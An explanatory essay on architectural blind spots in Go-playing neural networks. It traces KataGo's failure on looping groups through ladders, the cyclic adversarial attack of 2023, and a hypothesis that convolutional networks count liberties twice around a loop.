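# Architectural blind spots in game-playing networks: whether persistent exploits come from network design or from training

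## Go groups, game-playing networks, and what an architectural cause would mean

An architectural blind spot, in a program that plays a board game with a neural network, is a class of positions that the program keeps misjudging because of the network's design, whatever games it trained on. The best-known candidate comes from Go. Go programs overtook the strongest human players in 2016 and 2017, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that beats KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program, by capturing a large group of stones that loops back on itself. That opponent loses to amateurs. Proposed explanations for KataGo's failure include the network's design, the games in its training data, and training a program against itself, and the word "architectural" can cover more than one of these at a time. Distinguishing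 them requires some knowledge of Go and of how the networks compute.

### Groups, liberties and eyes

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. Stones never move, but a player can remove enemy stones by surrounding them completely. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

A group is a set of stones of one colour connected along the lines of the board, not diagonally. The British Go Association's *How to Play* calls this a "string", and the University of Alberta's *Tromp-Taylor go rules explained* calls it a "chain". A liberty is an empty point next to any stone of the group. When an enemy stone fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

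The rule is simple, but applying it can require looking at the whole board. Local information is enough to tell whether two neighbouring stones touch, but two distant stones belong to the same group if any path of stones of their colour joins them, and that path can run anywhere on the board. Liberties belong to the group as a whole, so an empty point that touches three stones of one group is still one liberty. Judging a group's safety therefore requires finding all its stones and counting each liberty only once.

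A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is safe from capture. Suppose a black group has two eyes of one point each, and White has already filled every liberty outside. White would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, but can fill only one per turn. The first stone would have no liberties of its own while the black group still had one, and the usual rules forbid that kind of self-capture, so White can't play in either eye. A group can also survive without two eyes. In the stand-off that players call seki, two opposing groups both survive because neither side can fill a shared liberty without losing its own stones.

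Eyes can also be false. Usually, the stones around a false eye connect to each other only through the eye itself, so the opponent can threaten some of them and force the owner to fill the space. As a shortcut, players treat an eye as false if the opponent holds two or more of the four points diagonal to it. KataGo's developer, David Wu, explains in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that this shortcut fails for groups that form a loop. Stones that look cut off from each other at the eye are still connected around the loop. The two-headed dragon, for example, lives with two eyes that both look false, and it fools people too, at least until someone explains it.

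A capturing race occurs when two opposing groups have cut each other off and neither can make two eyes. Here is a small one, with X for Black, O for White, and row 1 on the edge of the board. The outer stones all belong to groups that are already safe.

```
3   . O O O X X X X .
2   . O X X O O O X .
1   . O . . . . . X .
    a b c d e f g h i
```

The black pair at c2 and d2 has two liberties, c1 and d1. The three white stones from e2 to g2 have three liberties, e1, f1 and g1. Black loses the race even when moving first. Black fills g1, White fills c1, Black fills f1, and White plays d1 and captures the pair with one white liberty left. If both sides had started with three liberties, whoever moved first would have won. A player who miscounted the black pair's liberties as four would expect Black to win, and would be wrong about the fate of both groups. In real games the groups may contain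 dozens of stones, some liberties are shared, and eyes of different sizes change the count.

### Policy, value, search and self-play

Almost all strong Go programs descend from DeepMind's AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described a single neural network that takes a position and returns a policy and a value. The policy gives a probability for every possible move, and the value is a number estimating how the game will end.

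On top of the network sits a tree search. The program starts from the current position, steps down a tree of possible continuations, adds one new position at the bottom, and asks the network for its policy and value there. Then it repeats. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule that KataGo uses at each step down the tree, which is to take the move c with the highest score:

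V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average value of the positions already explored beneath the move, P(c) is the policy's probability for it, N(c) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the sum of those counts over all the moves available at that point. The search therefore favors a move if it has turned out well so far, or if the policy rates it highly and it has barely been explored. Visits measure the amount of search, and are roughly the number of positions examined before the program chooses a move. AlphaZero used 800 visits per move in training.

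Search can repair some of the network's mistakes. If the policy gives a good move a low probability, the search will still try it eventually, given enough visits. A wrong value is harder to fix, because the search must go deep enough to reach positions that the network evaluates correctly. Silver and colleagues argued that averaging over many positions lets the network's errors cancel out, which is reasonable for scattered errors. But capturing a large group takes many moves, and if the network scores the group as safe in nearly all the positions along the way, the average will also be wrong.

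Training uses games that the program plays against itself. After each game the network's weights shift so as to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the actual result, v the value that the network gave, p(a) the policy's probability for move a, and π(a) the share of the search that went to that move. In words: predict who won, and predict what the search would choose. Since the search plays better than the bare network, the network is always learning from a stronger version of itself, and a better network then makes the search stronger again. AlphaZero's run for Go took 21 million games. KataGo's main run in Wu's paper took 4.2 million, partly because its network also predicts who will own each point of the board at the end, which gives feedback about *where* a judgement went wrong and not just that the game was lost.

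There were decent reasons to expect this process to remove weaknesses. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, describe self-play as a natural curriculum in which the opponent is always at the right level. Wang and colleagues point out that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real self-play can leave weaknesses that the idealised versions would remove, and looping groups are a plausible example. Suppose both copies of the program wrongly score such a group as safe. Neither has a reason to attack or defend it, so the game ends with the group still on the board. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules common in computer Go, stones still on the board count for their owner. The final score therefore confirms the wrong judgement, and the network trains on that score.

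### How convolution, pooling and attention move information

The network stores a list of numbers for each of the board's 361 points. In KataGo, the list starts as 18 yes-or-no facts, including whether the point has a stone, which colour it is, and whether its group has exactly one, two or three liberties. AlphaZero's network received little more than the stones and their recent history. Neither input gives the liberty count of a group with four or more, so the network has to compute it.

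A 3×3 convolution replaces the list at each point with a weighted combination of the lists at that point and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Information therefore moves one point per layer. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the width of the region that can affect an output, which is one plus the sum of (filter width − 1) over all the layers when the filter moves one point at a time. Each 3×3 layer adds two, so after k layers a point has received information from a square of side 2k+1. After nine layers, the centre of a Go board has received information from every other point, while a signal needs 18 layers to get from one corner to the opposite one. The largest network in Wu's paper has one 5×5 layer followed by forty 3×3 layers, which gives a square of side 85, far bigger than the board.

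So distance is not the obstacle, but tracing a group is harder than covering distance because the network has to follow the stones. One method is to mark a stone, then its neighbours of the same colour, then theirs, with each round of marking using at least one layer. A square ring with nine stones on a side contains 32 stones, and the two farthest apart are 16 steps from each other along the ring. Forty layers are enough for that, but a group that snakes back and forth across the board could need more. Convolution also shares its weights between points but not between layers, so training has to produce the marking rule separately in every layer that uses it.

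Influence also fades with distance. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that inputs near the centre of the region reach the output by many routes through the layers and inputs at its rim by very few, so influence falls off roughly as a bell curve. For n plain layers with equal weights and filters of width k, the curve has a standard deviation of √(n(k² − 1)/12). For forty layers with filters of width three, that is about five points, against a theoretical reach of forty in each direction. This result applies to simple or untrained networks, and Luo and colleagues found that the effective region grows during training. It therefore doesn't limit what a convolutional network can do once trained.

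KataGo's layers come in pairs called residual blocks. Each block computes a correction from two convolutions and adds it to the block's input, which bypasses the convolutions through a skip connection. Skip connections make deep networks easier to train and preserve early information about the board for later layers. According to Luo and colleagues' analysis, they also shrink the effective region somewhat, because they carry information forward without spreading it across the board.

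Wu's main change to the design was global pooling. In two or three of the blocks, the network computes the average and maximum, over the whole board, of some of the values stored at each point, and feeds the results back to every point. The original AlphaZero network had no layer that could combine information from the whole board. Removing global pooling from KataGo made training take about 1.6 times as long to reach the same strength. Global pooling helps with questions such as who is ahead or whether a useful threat exists somewhere on the board. It helps much less with connection, because an average over the board gives the amount of something but not its location, so the network cannot use it to tell that two stones on opposite sides of a loop belong to the same group.

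Attention, the central operation of a transformer, has no such restriction. Each point produces a query, a key and a value (an unrelated use of the word), each a short list of numbers. The network compares each point's query with every point's key, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and gives the point the weighted average of all the values. On a 19×19 board, that means 361 × 361, or about 130,000, comparisons in each layer. Any point can draw on any other in one step, and which ones it draws on depends on the board position. But attention has no built-in notion of a Go group. The network still has to learn how to identify which distant stones are connected, and it too must do so within a fixed number of layers.

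### Four explanations and what they predict

Many rules can fit the same training games. An inductive bias is the tendency of a network design, together with its training method, to favor some of those rules over others. Silver and colleagues explained, for example, that Go suits convolution because its rules are the same all over the board, which matches the shared weights, and its liberties are defined by adjacency, which matches the small filters. Chess fits less well because queens can cross the board in one move and pawns move only forward. The same design still mastered chess, which *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, describes as surprising. A poor match between design and game evidently need not stop a network from learning, but it may affect what the network learns where the training games fit more than one rule.

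With that in hand, "the cause is architectural" turns out to mean at least three things.

An architectural cause may mean a representation limit, where no setting of the network's weights gives the right answer on some class of positions. This claim only makes sense for networks of a given size, because a Go board has finitely many positions and a wide and deep enough network could in principle store the right answer to each. The claim is worth taking seriously for networks that people can actually build, where a group might wind further than the layers can trace.

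A learning bias is a weaker claim. Suitable weights exist, but training settles on a simpler rule that is wrong in some cases. The shortcut for false eyes would be such a rule. It is local, takes little compute and is nearly always correct, so a network that relied on it would lose very few training games. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar suggestion from KataGo's developer, that convolutional networks learn a local method for deciding whether a group is alive and that this method fails on larger groups.

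The cause may instead be a gap in the training data, where the positions that distinguish the right rule from the wrong one are too rare for a network to learn the right rule. Calling this architectural is a mistake, since any network trained on those games would have the same problem. But from the outside it looks just like a learning bias, because in both cases a strong program makes an elementary error about an unusual shape.

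Tseng and colleagues suggest a fourth possible cause, self-play itself. A program that only plays an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may stop exploring and settle into a way of judging groups that neither side challenges. Adding the missing positions to the training data would fix a simple data gap. But if self-play caused the gap, further self-play will continue to leave other weaknesses undetected even after those positions are added.

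The four explanations make different predictions about what happens when researchers change one thing at a time.

| Cause | A larger network of the same design | More examples of the failing kind | A different architecture | An attacker that adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation limit | Same failure, or failure only on longer and more winding groups if extra layers help | Errors persist even on the examples used in training | Failure can disappear, if the new design lacks the limit | Keeps winning within the class that the network cannot represent |
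| Learning bias | Little change while the simple wrong rule remains the easiest to learn | Cures the examples and close relatives; unfamiliar variants still fail | Different errors, or a different error rate, on the same data | Finds variants just outside the training examples |
| Data gap | Little change, since the missing positions stay missing | Failure fades, on new variants too, once the examples are varied enough | Same failure on the same data | Wins at first; each new attack costs more as coverage grows |
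| Self-play habits | Same failure, since both copies still share it | Helps with the positions supplied; other weaknesses remain | Same failure under the same kind of self-play | Keeps finding new weaknesses until training includes different opponents |

Of these tests, the best evidence for a representation limit is a network that still gets its training examples wrong after long training on them, though poor training could produce the same result. Success on those examples is weaker evidence against such a limit than it seems, because a network can memorise a few thousand looping groups without learning what a loop is. Success on new examples unlike those in training is better evidence.

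Comparing two architectures only tests the features that differ between them. Convolution and attention differ in how much of the board a single layer can take in, but both are used in networks of fixed depth, trained in much the same way. If both fail in the same way, that rules out causes peculiar to convolution but leaves open a bias common to deep networks in general.

Tseng and colleagues distinguish a fixed attack, which a program can train against, from a new one that someone develops against the finished defence. Under every row of the table, the second kind can succeed at least for a while, so a win alone is weak evidence about the cause. It is more useful to know what the new winning positions look like and how much computation the attacker used to find them, compared with the defender's computation.

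The causes can also act together, and I would guess that most people who work on this expect them to. Self-play could keep loops rare in the training data, and a learning bias could then determine which wrong rule the network learns for them. In the Go Magic interview, Wu attributes the problem partly to the training data and partly to looping groups being different from other groups. If both causes act, extra examples should help a great deal but still leave some failures. We would expect much the same from a learning bias alone, so this result would make it hard to tell the two explanations apart.

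Search complicates all of these comparisons. A network may misjudge a group when it plays on its policy alone, yet win the game at several thousand visits because the search finds the capture in time. A larger network might also lose less often because it directs the search better, even if it evaluates loops no more accurately. The network's evaluation of a position before any search is more direct evidence about architecture, and a win rate is hard to interpret without the number of visits.

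## Ladders, looping groups and the cyclic attack, 2017 to 2023

Go networks from different developers made some of the same elementary mistakes years before anyone trained a program to exploit them. The best-documented mistakes involve the ladder, often the first tactic a beginner learns.

### Ladders

In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board. The group has one liberty left, so its owner extends into it, which gives the group two. The attacker fills one of them, and the sequence repeats one step further on. Here is a ladder partway through, with X for Black, O for White, and Black to move.

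```
8   . . . . . . . .
7   . . . . . . * .
6   . . . . . . . .
5   . . . X O . . .
4   . . X O O X . .
3   . X O O X . . .
2   . . X X . . . .
1   . . . . . . . .
    a b c d e f g h
```

Black plays e6, which leaves the white group a single liberty at f5. White extends to f5, Black plays g5, White extends to f6, Black plays f7, and White extends to g6. On an otherwise empty board, this pattern continues to the edge, where White runs out of room and loses the whole group. If White already had a stone at the point marked with an asterisk, the move at g6 would connect to it, the group would have three liberties, and Black could no longer catch it. Black would also be left with a trail of weak stones on either side of the escaped group, and would usually lose the game as a result.

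Players call the stone at the asterisk a ladder breaker. In a real game it can be on the far side of the board, dozens of moves away. The moves in between are almost all forced, so a person can look along the diagonal and see who wins. A program has to either search the whole sequence or use a network that can carry information down the diagonal.

AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 DeepMind program that preceded AlphaZero, learned Go entirely from self-play and was slow to learn ladders. The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* contrasted the program with human novices, who notice that a ladder's pattern repeats and extrapolate from it.

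Facebook's ELF OpenGo, an open reimplementation of AlphaZero, let outsiders study this kind of system more closely. An early version won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) collected 100 ladder positions and tested the network on them throughout a training run of about 20 million games. The network's handling of ladders generally improved while the size of the training steps stayed fixed, got worse each time the researchers reduced that size, and then recovered. It still made mistakes late in training, and raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits per move reduced but didn't eliminate them. Facebook AI (2019) noted that ladders depend on anticipation more than many other sequences do, and reading one can mean looking 30 or more moves ahead.

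Tian and colleagues suspected that convolutional networks lack the right inductive bias for ladders and memorise particular situations instead. They didn't test this, but David Wu had already run relevant experiments. In 2017 and 2018, before KataGo, Wu kept public notes on a test project under the username lightvector. In one experiment, he trained a convolutional network to mark every group that a ladder could capture, rather than to predict the next move. Three or four residual blocks were enough to solve ladders about ten spaces long, which is close to the farthest that so few layers can carry information. Near that limit, the network's confidence dropped, and it gave a working ladder a probability of perhaps 70% instead of more than 95%.

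Wu then added a block designed for ladders. It skews the board so that diagonals become columns and takes running averages along them, which lets a signal travel the length of a diagonal in one step. With this block, the network solved ladders that extended well beyond the reach of its convolutions. But a network trained to predict human players' moves still didn't learn ladders when Wu added the same block to it.

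Wu guessed that the training games caused the problem. Strong players can read ladders, so they rarely start one that fails or run from one that works. Whether a ladder works therefore correlates strongly with whether it appears on the board at all, and the network gets little evidence about the rule itself. If Wu is right, a plain convolutional network can represent the rule for short ladders, a shallow one is limited in representing it for long ladders, and learning from human games adds a data gap in both cases.

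Self-play should fill some of that gap, since a weak program will start many ladders that fail. ELF OpenGo trained on 20 million self-play games, and its network of 20 residual blocks was deep enough to connect any two points on the board, yet it still hadn't mastered ladders. Neither too few layers nor the habits of human players can explain that, so the learning bias that Tian and colleagues suspected remains plausible.

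Self-play evidently teaches these networks something about ladders. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* examined the network of Leela Zero, a volunteer-run reproduction of AlphaGo Zero, and traced the detection of ladder breakers to a small part of it. This detection wasn't reliable. Later networks also had trouble with ladders, according to *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024).

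The repair that worked best was to read ladders with ordinary code and give the network the result as an input, marking the stones that a ladder would capture. The network then only had to learn how to respond. Wu had first tried training the network to predict ladders alongside the next move. It became good at short local captures but not at long ladders, unless Wu gave the ladder task so much weight that move prediction suffered. Even with the added input, the network sometimes tried to escape a ladder that was marked as hopeless, presumably because strong players hardly ever do this and the network had few examples of the consequences.

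KataGo uses the same kind of input. Wang and colleagues consider ladders solved in KataGo, while other programs still misread them even at thousands of visits per move. Wang and colleagues also note that such repairs are limited because someone has to know about the weakness and be able to program the right answer.

### Large groups and two-headed dragons

Wu's notes from 2018 also describe trouble with large groups. In one test position, a group was about to lose one of its eyes and needed to make another. A network of five residual blocks found the right move when the two eye locations were close together and missed it when they were far apart. Wu tried adding a layer that takes the maximum of some values over all the stones of a connected group, so that information crosses the group in one step. He also tried dilated convolution, which looks at points two or three spaces away instead of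 immediate neighbours. Both methods fixed positions of this kind and helped in large capturing races.

The group-wide layer did not clearly make the program stronger, though. The new network won 292 of 600 games against the old one. Wu suggested this might be because such positions are too rare to matter much. If so, training would also do little to teach a program about large groups, because it would win just as often without understanding them.

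More layers help a network connect distant parts of the board, but they don't seem to be enough. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page warns that a network of six residual blocks cannot take in the whole board and will be especially weak with very large groups and capturing races. It adds that Go networks in general already have this weakness to some degree.

Groups that form a loop are a special case. The classic example is the two-headed dragon, shown here with row 1 on the edge of the board. The outer white stones all belong to safe groups, and the white group inside has two eyes of its own.

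```
10  . . . O O . . . .
9   . O O X X O . . .
8   O X X X . X O O .
7   O X O O X X X X O
6   O X O O O O O X O
5   O X O . O . O X O
4   O X O O O O O X O
3   O X X X X O O X O
2   . O O X . X X X O
1   . . . O X X O O .
    a b c d e f g h i
```

Black's only liberties are e8 and e2. White holds two of the four points diagonal to each, so both eyes look false under the usual shortcut. The black stones to the left and right of e8 touch only across the empty point, and a player looking at that area alone would expect White to cut them apart. But both arms of the loop run down to e2. If White played e8, both arms would still have a liberty at e2 and the new white stone would have none, so the usual rules forbid the move. For the same reason, White can't play e2. Black is alive, but a player can see this only by following the stones around the loop.

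In *Ars Technica article about go*, a Go forum discussion about the first news of the attack on KataGo, Wu (posting as lightvector) recalled testing ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero on looping groups a couple of years earlier and finding that both had a great deal of trouble. Two-headed dragons, like ladders, were by then a known source of misjudgements in AlphaZero-style programs. Wu argued that training hadn't fixed this because a rule that ignores loops still gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of natural games. Even where the rule ought to fail, the group often happens to be alive. Professional games contain too few examples to train on.

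Judging the dragon by its eyes underestimates how safe it is. The attack that Wang and colleagues found depends on the opposite error, in which the program scores a loop as safe when it is in serious danger.

### Training a program to beat one opponent

Wang and colleagues learned of KataGo's weakness with looping groups only after their program had found it. They held one version of KataGo fixed as the victim and trained a second program, the adversary, only on games against it. They could run the victim's network on any position but did not read its weights. The method resembles AlphaZero's, with three changes.

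The adversary learned only from its own turns because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. An ordinary program's search models the opponent as choosing moves the same way it does, but the adversary's search drew KataGo's moves from KataGo's own policy. This let it find lines that worked against KataGo but would fail against a sensible opponent. This model of KataGo was imperfect because the real KataGo searches before it moves. A more accurate version ran KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns in the adversary's search, but this multiplied the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

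The remaining change was a schedule of gradually harder opponents. The adversary started from random weights and would have lost every game to a full-strength KataGo, so it first played an early, weak version. Once it was winning more than half its games, it moved on to a later version. When it reached the strongest network, that network played with 2 visits per move, and the number doubled each time the adversary's win rate reached 75%, up to 131,072.

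The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secured one corner, left a few stones in KataGo's territory and passed. KataGo then passed too and lost under the computer scoring rules. The adversary won 99.9% of its games this way against KataGo without search. After Wang and colleagues added a hard-coded rule against premature passing, the same adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. Training a new adversary against the patched KataGo produced the cyclic attack.

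The cyclic adversary's network had 6 residual blocks, compared with 40 in the strongest victim. Training it took about a million games and 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

Early in training, the adversary won by exploiting scattered errors in how weak versions of KataGo counted liberties. About 40% of the way through, it was regularly beating the strongest network without search by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, most of which did not form loops. It surrounded them with single stones that KataGo could have captured but often didn't. This hardly ever worked against 4,096 visits, because KataGo could usually still save the group until just before the capture, and a modest search found the danger in time. The adversary then shifted to loops, and later to loops whose fate was settled further in advance. KataGo's network therefore misjudged other large groups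 too, but loops were where its search failed to correct the mistake.

### How the cyclic attack unfolds

Wang and colleagues describe one game in detail, with KataGo as Black. The adversary opens so poorly that KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary starts building a small group in one quarter of the board that would normally be judged dead. Elsewhere it stays near the edges and leaves the centre to Black. At move 74 it starts using the dead stones to set up an encirclement. KataGo has surrounded these stones with a black group that loops around and connects to itself, and over the next hundred moves or so the adversary slowly surrounds that loop from outside.

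Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the group with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find, but it played elsewhere. After that the group was lost, although play continued for another 109 moves. In games like this one, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until very late, and its evaluation often collapses only one move before the capture.

Against the strongest KataGo network of the time, without the rule against passing, the adversary used 600 visits per move and got these results.

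| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo already surpasses the best humans at a few hundred visits. At 10 million visits, one move takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware. With a sample of only fifty games, the true rate in the last row could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, which is still more than half.

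The adversary both wins and loses by large margins. On the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the sample games against an opponent using 10 million visits include wins by 89.5 to 167.5 points and losses by 127.5 and 282.5. The losses are heavy because the adversary has given up most of the board if it fails to capture the loop. It wins only on boards of 12×12 or larger, which are also the only boards on which it builds loops.

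The adversary plays ordinary Go very badly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points with one colour and 65.5 with the other. It then played more than 2,300 games against the public over a month on KGS, an online Go server, and ended up at around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. Its search still modelled these human opponents as KataGo, so it may have lost some games it would otherwise have won, but probably not many.

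Extra search did help KataGo. An expert on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost using 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in at least eight of the ten. But the final adversary had trained against much deeper searches and adapted to them. In its wins over KataGo at 10 million visits, the decisive mistake came 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 against the weaker search. When the team gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost at 1 million, it chose a losing move in all five. The network was wrong almost all the way to the capture, so even that much search had few correct evaluations to draw on.

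### Other programs and human attackers

Wang and colleagues next ran the same adversary, with no further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo up to 80,000, while the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's moves instead of theirs.

These numbers don't show that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo were nearly immune. The attack works only if the opponent builds the loop and then leaves it undefended for a hundred moves, and small differences in style can prevent either. The adversary also did badly against some versions of KataGo. An early one often escaped, apparently because it played many unnecessary defensive moves when ahead and some happened to save the group. Training an adversary against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo from the start would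 be a fairer test. Still, the world's best players almost never beat these programs, so even a few wins by a beginner-level adversary show that the weakness exists.

Human attackers could adapt to each opponent, and their results are stronger evidence. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert and a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and then played the strategy without computer help. Pelrine starts with a group that draws the program into building the loop around it, then surrounds the loop and closes the last escape before the program responds. Pelrine must also watch the rest of the board, or the capture won't be enough to win.

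Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was the strongest program on KGS at the time. Pelrine also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would hardly ever lose to anyone. In that game the encirclement had many gaps, and the program could easily have made a living group inside it or captured some of the surrounding stones, but it did neither. Pelrine also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move.

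Other people then used the strategy against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai (a program related to Leela Zero) and FineArt (a strong Chinese program). Gleave and colleagues link to a video that teaches it. Another video, on the Chinese site Bilibili, showed prepared positions with looping groups that KataGo, FineArt and Golaxy, another leading Chinese program, misjudged. A misjudged position is weaker evidence than a lost game, because the program might never let an opponent reach that position, but FineArt has also lost games to the strategy.

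### Why the shared failure leaves the cause open

Other programs also misjudge loops, so KataGo's errors are unlikely to come from a bug, an unlucky training run or one of Wu's changes to the AlphaZero design. KataGo has global pooling and receives the liberty counts of weak groups as input, while ELF OpenGo follows AlphaZero and has neither. Both fail, so the presence or absence of these features cannot fully explain the problem.

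The programs are not fully independent, however. Wu notes that Leela Zero trained at various points on data from ELF OpenGo's networks, and that the two programs can run each other's networks. Agreement between those two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between either of them and KataGo. FineArt and Golaxy are proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily judge how different they are.

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are too similar for their shared failure to identify a single cause. All three use convolutional networks with residual blocks and learned from self-play, and large loops are rare in games between strong players. A limit on what convolution can represent would make them fail in the same way, but so would a learning bias, a gap in the training data, or the tendency of two identical players to leave the same groups alone. Testing a fourth program of the same type would do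 very little to distinguish these explanations.

Gleave and colleagues go further and take the wins against several programs, together with a separate DeepMind result, as strong evidence that the AlphaZero approach is intrinsically vulnerable. In the DeepMind work, an attacker trained against a replica of AlphaZero won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. They may well be right about the vulnerability, but "the AlphaZero approach" means both a convolutional network and self-play, so their conclusion leaves open which of the two to change.

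Wu made more progress on ladders by keeping the convolutional network and changing what it learned from. In the 2023 work on loops, the closest comparison to that experiment is the adversary. Its network is also convolutional, with far fewer layers than KataGo's, but it trained on games full of loops and learned to judge them well enough to win. This counts against the idea that a 40-block convolutional network can't represent the danger. It isn't decisive, because the adversary may have learned when KataGo fails to respond rather than when a loop is in danger. In four of the ten losses that the team examined, the adversary also missed a chance to capture the loop and let KataGo escape.

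## Why a convolutional network might count liberties twice, 2023

The attack by Wang and colleagues revealed a weakness in KataGo but not its cause. David Wu gave the most detailed explanation in early 2023, in a discussion of the attack on the website LessWrong, where he guessed how KataGo had learned to count liberties. Because each convolution reaches only the neighbouring points, Wu compared the process to a game of telephone, in which information about the far end of a group is passed along dozens of times.

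### Totals that pass from stone to stone

Wu guesses that the network counts the liberties of a long group by reserving a few channels in each layer (a channel is one of the numbers stored at every point) to pass running totals along the stones. For example, a stone in the middle of a horizontal line might have an empty point to its north and an enemy stone to its south. If it receives a total of three liberties from its east neighbour, it would add its own and pass four to the west. If it receives one from its west neighbour, it would pass two to the east. It would pass nothing about this group to the enemy stone.

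Write l(s) for the number of liberties next to stone s, and m(s→n) for the total that s passes to its neighbour n. At each step,

m(s→n) = l(s) + the sum of m(u→s) over every neighbour u of s in the group except n

The stone's count is l(s) plus all the totals it receives. The total it sends to a neighbour n leaves out the total it received from n, so that total is never sent straight back.

This method is correct on a line of stones or a group that branches like a tree. Only one route leads from any liberty to any stone, so each reading includes each liberty once, and the readings stop changing when the totals have reached the tips of the branches. A loop has no tips, so a total can go all the way round and return to the stone where it started. The method can't distinguish the returning total from a new one, so it adds that stone's liberty again and passes the total on. On a Go forum, lightvector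 (Wu's username) described the same method as walking along the group in every direction and counting until the stones run out.

In the LessWrong discussion, Wu also described two rules a network might learn for counting a group's liberties. The first counts each empty point next to the group once. The second is a recursive sum that starts with the number of empty points next to one stone, adds the same count for each neighbouring stone of its colour, and continues outward without turning back. It subtracts the extra counts wherever the group borders an empty point on more than one side.

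Even in a small group, adding up each stone's empty neighbours can count a liberty twice. Three black stones at c3, d3 and d4 have three, two and three empty neighbours, which add up to eight, but the group has only seven liberties because c4 touches two of the stones. A couple of layers are enough to detect the overlap and subtract one, since the points involved are close together.

The first rule is more elegant, but Wu argued that the second is easier to compute. For the second to always agree with the first, the computation would have to record every stone and point it had already visited. Programmers often forget this check, and their code then works on trees but fails on loops. In a convolutional network, the record could take a lot of storage. In its most literal form, each total would carry a mark for each of the board's 361 points, while the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues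 attacked stores 256 numbers per point for everything it computes. Methods that need less storage may exist. For example, the network could cut the loop at one place and then count it as a chain. But training would have to find such a method and reinforce it.

### A ring of 12 stones

The second rule goes wrong, for example, on a ring of 12 stones, each with one liberty that no other stone touches, so that the true count is 12. Each stone's count starts at 1, for its own liberty. Each step adds one liberty from each direction, so the count after t steps is 1 + 2t, which exceeds 12 from the sixth step on.

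Now break the link between two neighbouring stones and keep everything else the same, which leaves an open chain. The stone in position p has p − 1 stones on one side and 12 − p on the other, so it reads

1 + min(t, p − 1) + min(t, 12 − p)

which can never exceed 12.

| Steps | Any stone in the ring | Sixth stone of the open chain | End stone of the open chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
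| 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| 6 | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| 11 | 23 | 12 | 12 |
| 20 | 41 | 12 | 12 |

The ring's total passes the true count between the fifth and sixth steps and keeps rising. By step 20 it includes every liberty three or four times. A larger ring overcounts in the same way, but later. With 32 stones, the total first exceeds the true count at step 16, and at step 40 it is 81. Extra layers let a network reach the end of a long chain, but on a loop they only let it count the same liberties more times.

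A real network wouldn't follow this formula exactly. It has a fixed number of layers, and training can make the totals level off, since the difference between 30 liberties and 40 rarely matters in a game. The direction of the error (too many liberties) carries over to KataGo, but the number 41 doesn't.

If applied to every loop, the formula would also predict double counting in small ones, such as a two-by-two block of stones or the stones around a one-point eye. Wu expected the network to handle these well, because a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape and such shapes appear constantly in training. The explanation therefore applies only to groups whose large-scale outline is a ring, however thick or uneven the ring is up close.

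However, KataGo receives the correct count as an input once a group is down to three liberties. If inflated liberty counts were the whole problem, its evaluation should start to become more accurate at that point, but Wang and colleagues found that it often collapsed only one move before the capture.

### The same error with eyes

Overcounting eyes would help explain why KataGo detects the problem so late. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu wrote that all the tests from the outside suggested that KataGo misjudges eyes in the same way as liberties.

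In a simple case, the ring of 12 stones has a single eye that borders only one of them. Information about the eye travels around the ring in both directions and reaches every other stone twice, once from each side. After 12 steps it has also returned to the stone where it started. The count at every stone is then at least two eyes, while on the open chain it would be one.

Counting one eye as two matters far more than an error in a large liberty count. Groups with two or more eyes live whatever surrounds them, and Wu noted that the training data are almost perfectly consistent about this. A network that detects two eyes therefore gains little from also using the liberty count. An inflated liberty count has less predictable effects. A group with many liberties and no eyes still dies if all the groups around it have two eyes, so a network might or might not classify it as safe.

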